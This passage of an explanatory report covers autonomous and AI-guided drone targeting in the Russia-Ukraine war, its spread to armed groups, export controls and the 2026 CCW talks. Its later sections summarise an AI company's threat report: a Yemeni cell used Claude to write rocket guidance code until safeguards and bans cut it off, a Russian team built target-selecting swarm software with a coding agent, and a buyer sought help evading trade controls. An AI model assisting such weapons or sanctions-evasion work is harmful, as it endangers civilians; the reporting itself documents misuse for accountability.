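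That condition suggests asking how many matching objects the drone could have found when it began searching. If the station had one propane tank and the operators knew where it was, the software mainly helped them hit an object they had already chosen. If there were several tanks, or the drone could have strayed to a neighbouring site, the software had to select among possible targets. There are also far more opportunities for a mistake in a city than on open sea, where the seeker may have only one ship in view.

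According to the Ukrainian experts, the software recognized a category of object and not a particular tank, so "machine target selection" is the better description. But its choice was much narrower than in Kokhanovskyy's account, where drones attacked anything they found in an area. Many headlines used the phrase "fully autonomous", which describes the last part of the flight better than the whole attack. People still chose to send explosives to a gas station in a city, and they are responsible for that under either reading.

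### Ukraine's tests and the reports of autumn 2026

Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal. But Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently left office as defence minister, told the New York Times in an interview published on 31 July 2026 that Ukraine's armed forces were testing AI systems that selected targets independently in Russian-annexed Crimea. As of late August, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from attacks by these systems.

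The tests fit an aim Fedorov had already stated publicly. In June, while still minister, he said that "cheap drones will search for targets and destroy them" in the next stage of the war, according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*. He said Russia would eventually learn to stop Ukraine's existing medium-range drones, and Ukraine would then need something new. In the July interview, he also argued that robots and drones should do the fighting whenever possible to save soldiers' lives, as NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* reports.

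Fedorov has promoted military drones for years and may overstate what they can do, so his statement does not establish how well the systems work. It is still fairly strong evidence that the tests took place, because it is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's official position. Crimea may be an attractive place to test them because it has no Ukrainian ground troops for a drone to attack by mistake. Euromaidan Press's sources said that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, were wary of autonomous weapons, especially where friendly fire was possible. But a mistake would be just as dangerous for Crimea's large civilian population.

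By October, some Ukrainian reports described machine target selection as a normal option for frontline units. LB.ua's *It Is Already Impossible to Stop the Development* (2026) cites the Khartia Brigade as saying that its Bumblebee drones could pick out a target from a database, lock on and strike it. The drone could work with or without a pilot, so whether it counted as autonomous could change from one flight to the next.

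*Found It, Hit It. Now Without an Operator*, the headline of a Radio Svoboda report (Martyshchenko, 2026), makes a similar claim about Ukrainian forces. A remark quoted with it describes AI that detects a target a kilometre away, before the person sees it, and marks it with a small square. The square may simply help a pilot who still decides whether to attack, so the remark is better evidence of automatic recognition than of machine target selection.

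Claims about Russia also multiplied. In October, the deputy commander of Ukraine's air force said that Russia was using elements of AI to recognize targets and plan attacks on cities, including Odesa (Ukrinform, *Russia Uses AI to Plan Attacks on Ukrainian Cities*, 2026). Planning happens before launch, when officers can still reject a target, so it differs from a drone choosing a target in flight. In November, Poda went further and wrote in *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (2026) that AI had helped Russian drones pick their own targets.

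These accounts do not show how often either army leaves the choice of target to a machine. Investigators can examine only the drones they can reach, and a successful attack destroys much of the evidence. Small Wars Journal notes that a drone without a data link may also leave no operator logs or video. The Molniyas were unusually informative because some failed to explode and their makers had not encrypted the software. If Russia encrypts later versions, as Ukrainian developers already do with their own drones, investigators may recover the computer but not learn what it was programmed to attack.

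Interviews can reveal practices that leave no wreckage, but interviewees often have something to gain. Ukraine benefits from publicizing Russian autonomy and risks criticism for its own. Companies benefit from advertising autonomy to buyers, unless buyers or regulators object to it. The less dramatic statements about scale are therefore the most useful. In June 2026, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder) described drones as "still mostly flown by pilots". In August, Meduza reported that the armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had already chosen.

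### The dispute over human control

In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross objects that users do not choose, or even know, exactly what these weapons will strike. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and to restrict the rest, for example by keeping them away from places where civilians are present. The Zaporizhzhia attack would have violated that restriction even if the drone had flown perfectly.

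The laws of war are part of the reason. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions. Small Wars Journal argues that these duties require human judgment, not just fast data processing. A program may recognize propane tanks without being able to determine whether people are sheltering beside them or whether destroying the tanks is worth the risk to those people. The journal adds that responsibility is harder to assign when the developer, manufacturer, commander and state all contributed to an attack that nobody specifically approved.

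Supporters of greater autonomy reply that people make these judgments badly in combat. CSIS notes that fatigue, stress and uneven skill impair human operators, and argues that automatic recognition can reduce these problems. Human control does not guarantee restraint either, since the pilots in the "human safari" attacks could see on live video that they were pursuing civilians. Automation might reduce the mistakes exhausted pilots make, but it would not prevent a commander from choosing an unlawful target.

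So far, the field evidence does not show that machines make fewer errors. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company, said its software identified Russian targets with over 80% certainty and would soon match the best pilots. But the percentages in the founder's demonstration appeared beside individual vehicles, so they seem to be the software's confidence in each identification, not the share of identifications that were correct.

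Mistaking a car for a tank endangers civilians more than overlooking a tank does. The risk depends on the mix of vehicles in the area as well as on the software. Suppose, for illustration, that a program detects 80% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. Near the front, among ten of each, it would flag eight military vehicles and, on average, half a civilian one, so about 6% of the vehicles it flagged would be civilian. In a town with ten military vehicles and 200 civilian ones, it would flag eight military vehicles and, on average, ten civilian ones, so more than half would be civilian. A fair comparison with human pilots would need the same figures for tired pilots in the same places.

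The pace of war may push armies to drop human approval before anyone collects such figures. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Hunder that Ukraine keeps a human in the loop for combat decisions but that AI systems could eventually outrun people. Tsvok expects both armies to link their weapons and data into networks within three to five years, leading to a "war of operating systems" in which the side with better data and faster decisions has the advantage. If one army gains from no longer waiting for human approval, the other will be under pressure to do the same. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that such incentives will lead machines to replace human targeting completely.

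Human control could also weaken while the rules stay the same. Both armies say their battlefield software only offers options to a commander, who makes the decision. In *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by the Dominican Republic Post, Marina Miron, a defence researcher at King's College London, said it was "impossible to find out" how far this is true. She added that commanders under time pressure often follow the AI's suggestions. An investigator can see that a drone has no antenna, but a log of approvals looks much the same whether the commander examined each target or accepted every suggestion.

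## The spread beyond Ukraine and the attempts to control it

Armed commercial drones have appeared in several conflicts outside Ukraine, and some armed groups had them years before the invasion. Terminal guidance on these cheap drones has spread much less, and its confirmed combat use has been by Russia and Ukraine. No case of a cheap drone choosing its own target has been confirmed outside this war. Export controls could slow the spread of armed commercial drones, terminal guidance and autonomous target selection, while the arms talks in Geneva concern only the last.

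### Armed groups with commercial drones

Between about 2014 and 2018, the Islamic State armed consumer drones on a large scale in Iraq and Syria. It also used them to scout, direct ground attacks and film propaganda. A central department standardized the munitions, and front companies bought the drones. The attacks alarmed and delayed opposing troops but did little serious damage, and American jamming countered most of them. But the group's own video from October 2017 shows an attack destroying a Syrian ammunition depot.

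On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small commercial drones carrying explosives to attack watchtowers, cameras and communications on the Gaza border. Israeli forces lost much of their view of the border just as Hamas fighters crossed it. In Africa, groups such as al-Shabaab in Somalia have used commercial drones mainly for reconnaissance.

The available counts miss much of the spread of commercial drones. The Drone Proliferation Dataset (CNAS, 2024) excludes them and records only transfers of "military-grade" aerial drones. It contains 633 transfers between 1995 and 1 September 2023, according to *droning on* in The Filing Drawer, a newsletter about datasets. CNAS concludes that Israel and the United States once used their hold on the market to limit the spread of military drones, and that transfers rose dramatically after Iran, China and Turkey began exporting.

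Leaving commercial drones out of the count matters most for armed groups. *Off The Shelf*, a study of these groups' drone use, found that counting only military-grade drones leaves just Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, all sponsored by Iran. Including commercial drones adds many more groups, most of which have no such sponsor.

Commercial drones have also improved independently of the war. DJI's first Phantom, sold in 2013, flew for 15 minutes and had a control range of 300 metres. DJI's Mavic 4 Pro, from 2025, flies for 51 minutes and has a range of more than 20 miles. *The Rising Threat of Non-State Actor Commercial Drone Use*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy at West Point, traces this progress through 22 DJI models. It identifies swarms, in which many drones operate together, as the greatest concern.

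Better drones have not reliably led to better attacks, however. Terrorism researchers describe the years from 2018 to 2024 as a plateau, in which most groups copied the Islamic State's methods and added little. The main exception was the Houthis, who had Iranian help with long-range drones. The researchers expect the war in Ukraine to end the plateau, because others can learn from it how to use drones in larger numbers, at higher speeds and over longer distances. The plateau is a reason to treat this forecast with caution. If a lack of cheap hardware had been the main obstacle, groups should have advanced steadily as the hardware improved.

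### How much of Operation Spiderweb a group could repeat

The forecast draws heavily on Operation Spiderweb. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service used truck trailers with false roofs to bring FPV drones close to Russian airbases. The roofs came off, dozens of drones flew out, and distant pilots steered them toward parked aircraft. In some cases, guidance software completed the attack. A few kilograms of explosive per drone were enough to set four-engined aircraft on fire, and Ukraine released video that made the damage hard for Russia to deny.

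The drones, which came from the commercial market along with their software, were probably the easiest part of the operation to obtain. Ukraine also had to learn where the aircraft would be, move explosives through an enemy country without discovery, prepare the pilots and coordinate attacks on several bases. RUSI's researchers count this kind of planning and support as part of the weapon. Israel, which also had a capable intelligence service, carried out a comparable attack the same month with drones it had smuggled into Iran. Some analysts reason that anyone could do something similar because the drones and software were commercial, but even analysts who stress how available the technology is consider an operation on this scale highly ambitious for an extremist group.

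A smaller attack would need much less than Spiderweb did. A group already operating in the target country has no hostile border to cross, and most civilian sites are less well guarded than a bomber base. Explosives would still be a serious obstacle, because skilled bomb makers are scarcer than drone pilots. But the Islamic State was already carrying out roughly this kind of attack, with a few armed drones, a decade ago. Spiderweb's reach, secrecy and coordination were new, and they were also what depended most on a state.

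### The slower spread of autonomy

Companies in the United States and Germany now make terminal guidance for small drones, but the record of its use in combat still comes from Ukraine, where these companies test and sell their products. No armed group is confirmed to have attacked with a commercial drone that had terminal guidance.

The nearest public evidence involves a rocket and comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report by the American AI company. It describes a cell in northern Yemen that used the company's Claude models to write guidance software for several weapons, including a rocket meant to home in on its target in the last phase of flight. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, but the test apparently failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

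Armed groups may also have less use for terminal guidance than armies do, because many of the places a group might attack have no jammers. The strongest reason for a group to want it would be a shortage of trained pilots.

There is no confirmed case outside the Ukraine war of a state or an armed group using machine target selection on cheap drones. Some terrorism researchers fear that one person could eventually launch dozens of drones that find their own targets, but nobody has yet documented such an attack.

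Developing autonomous weapons no longer requires a large arms company. Anthropic reports that a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, used its coding agent to write and test software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without human approval. Anthropic's evidence covers simulations and tests on real circuit boards, not use in combat.

### Why supply controls leak

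Export controls work best when a product has few makers and few legitimate buyers, but the parts of a guided drone have many of both. *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market* (Miller, Bresnick and colleagues, 2025) describes a global commercial market dominated by cheap drones with both civilian and military uses, many of them Chinese. The United States can restrict exports of its own computers, but China has far more influence over the supply of airframes, motors and cameras. The US government is worried about Chinese export controls and is trying to build up a domestic drone industry.

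Resale weakens even the controls that Western governments have. Nvidia does not sell its Jetson computers in Russia, yet investigators found them in Russian Molniya drones. A dealer in another country can buy one legally and then resell it, and the first purchase looks like an order from a company that makes warehouse robots.

In a second Russian case in Anthropic's report, a person who claimed to manage procurement for a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong who could supply European-made goods. In briefings, the buyer described the arrangement as a way around European trade controls. The goods were not drone computers, but the authorities face the same problem with both. Each request for a price or a list of suppliers looked like ordinary office work, which made the activity hard to detect.

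Software is harder still to control, because a government that can stop a shipment at a port cannot recall an open-source autopilot from everyone who has downloaded it. Spies can also steal programs that developers keep secret. Anthropic found that an operator whose methods matched those of Russian state espionage had stolen the complete developer's kit for a commercial drone vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built.

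Controls can still raise costs and cause delays. Suppose resale adds $250 to the price of each computer. An army that wants 100,000 must pay an extra $25 million and find enough dealers, which may take months and expose the supply network to investigators. An armed group that wants ten pays only $2,500 more. Price increases therefore hinder mass production much more than a single small attack. Against armed groups, controls on explosives and police attention to suspicious purchases may achieve more than restrictions on drone parts.

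AI companies can also cause delays, but they face a similar limit. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni cell's requests, and the company later banned the accounts it linked to the cell. By then, the cell had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

### The Geneva talks

Diplomats have instead tried to agree on what armies may do with autonomous weapons, whoever makes the parts. They meet under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties can add protocols on particular weapons. In 1995, the parties adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people, which observers often cite as a ban that came before the weapon was used. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

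A group of government experts spent three years drafting possible elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. Its chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. As summarized by the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), the elements call on states to keep these weapons under responsible human command, to limit the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, and to ensure that people can stop the weapon where feasible. They also rule out passing responsibility to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law and had not agreed on what to prohibit.

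Many governments wanted to turn these elements into a binding treaty. On 29 October, 163 countries supported a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that urged the CCW's parties to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China was one of nine that abstained. During the CCW Review Conference in November, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding agreement.

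The proposals differed in their deadlines as well as their legal force. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. Before the conference, Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed a slower timetable for the same goal.

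| Proposal or decision | Result the experts would work toward | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria and six other states | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

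The United States argued that governments could apply a non-binding document without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. It also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing humanitarian law covered these weapons. Supporters of a treaty answered that governments had not written that law with automated targeting in mind.

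The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. Its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the parties had settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the mandate says the experts will draft an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature". In 2028, they will report to the parties and recommend whether to adopt it as a binding protocol.

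This goes further than the previous mandate, which asked the experts only for elements of the instrument. Switzerland called the result a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Either description could prove right, because the 2028 recommendation also requires consensus, so a state that opposes a binding treaty can still block one.

Supporters could try to avoid the veto. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out in August that a majority of the CCW's parties could convene a negotiating conference under the convention's rules. The coalition counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate, one more than the 65 needed for a majority of 128, though they might not all support this route. Supporters could also turn to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. A treaty made without the United States and Russia would still not bind them, and Russia's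 army is one of the two with the most experience of these drones.

### Rules that inspectors cannot check

Even a treaty that every major power joined would be difficult to verify. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft from December 2025, describes an autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. A weapon given a preset description of its targets still counts. The elements adopted in September exclude weapons for which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the time of the attack. The rules would therefore normally cover machine target selection but not terminal guidance.

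An inspector could not tell from the outside whether a drone needs a pilot to choose its target, because both versions of the software can run on the same drone with the same camera and computer. One version waits until a pilot marks a truck, while the other marks a truck itself and starts the attack. An army could show inspectors the first version and install the second after they left.

Inspecting the code would help only a little, because armies would be reluctant to reveal programs that an enemy could learn to deceive, and engineers may change the software every few weeks during a war. Drones such as the Bumblebee can work with or without a pilot, so even an honest declaration that a brigade owns a thousand of them would not show how the crews used them on a particular day. Counting missiles or tanks is much easier, because converting one type into another takes time and leaves visible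 signs.

Supporters of regulation can reply that many laws of war work without inspections of this kind. The law forbids soldiers to shoot prisoners, and investigators examine what happened, but no inspector checks every rifle beforehand. Rules on autonomous weapons could work similarly. They could limit where and for how long armies may use the weapons, and require armies to keep records and have a named commander approve each mission. Investigators could then ask whether a commander had sent a weapon to search for targets in a city, and they would not first have to establish exactly what its software could do.

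Investigators could have looked for the people who ordered the Zaporizhzhia attack without reading the drone's code. Inspecting a drone factory would not have helped the UN inquiry into the "human safari" attacks.

Rules on use depend on evidence that the attacking army may control. Russia could refuse to hand over mission records as easily as it could refuse inspectors, and a falsified approval would be hard to distinguish from a real one. Such rules would probably have the most effect on armies that already investigate their own soldiers, or that need weapons and money from allies who insist on compliance. They would have much less effect on an armed group that attacks civilians deliberately, because the law already forbids those attacks whether a person or a machine picks the victim.
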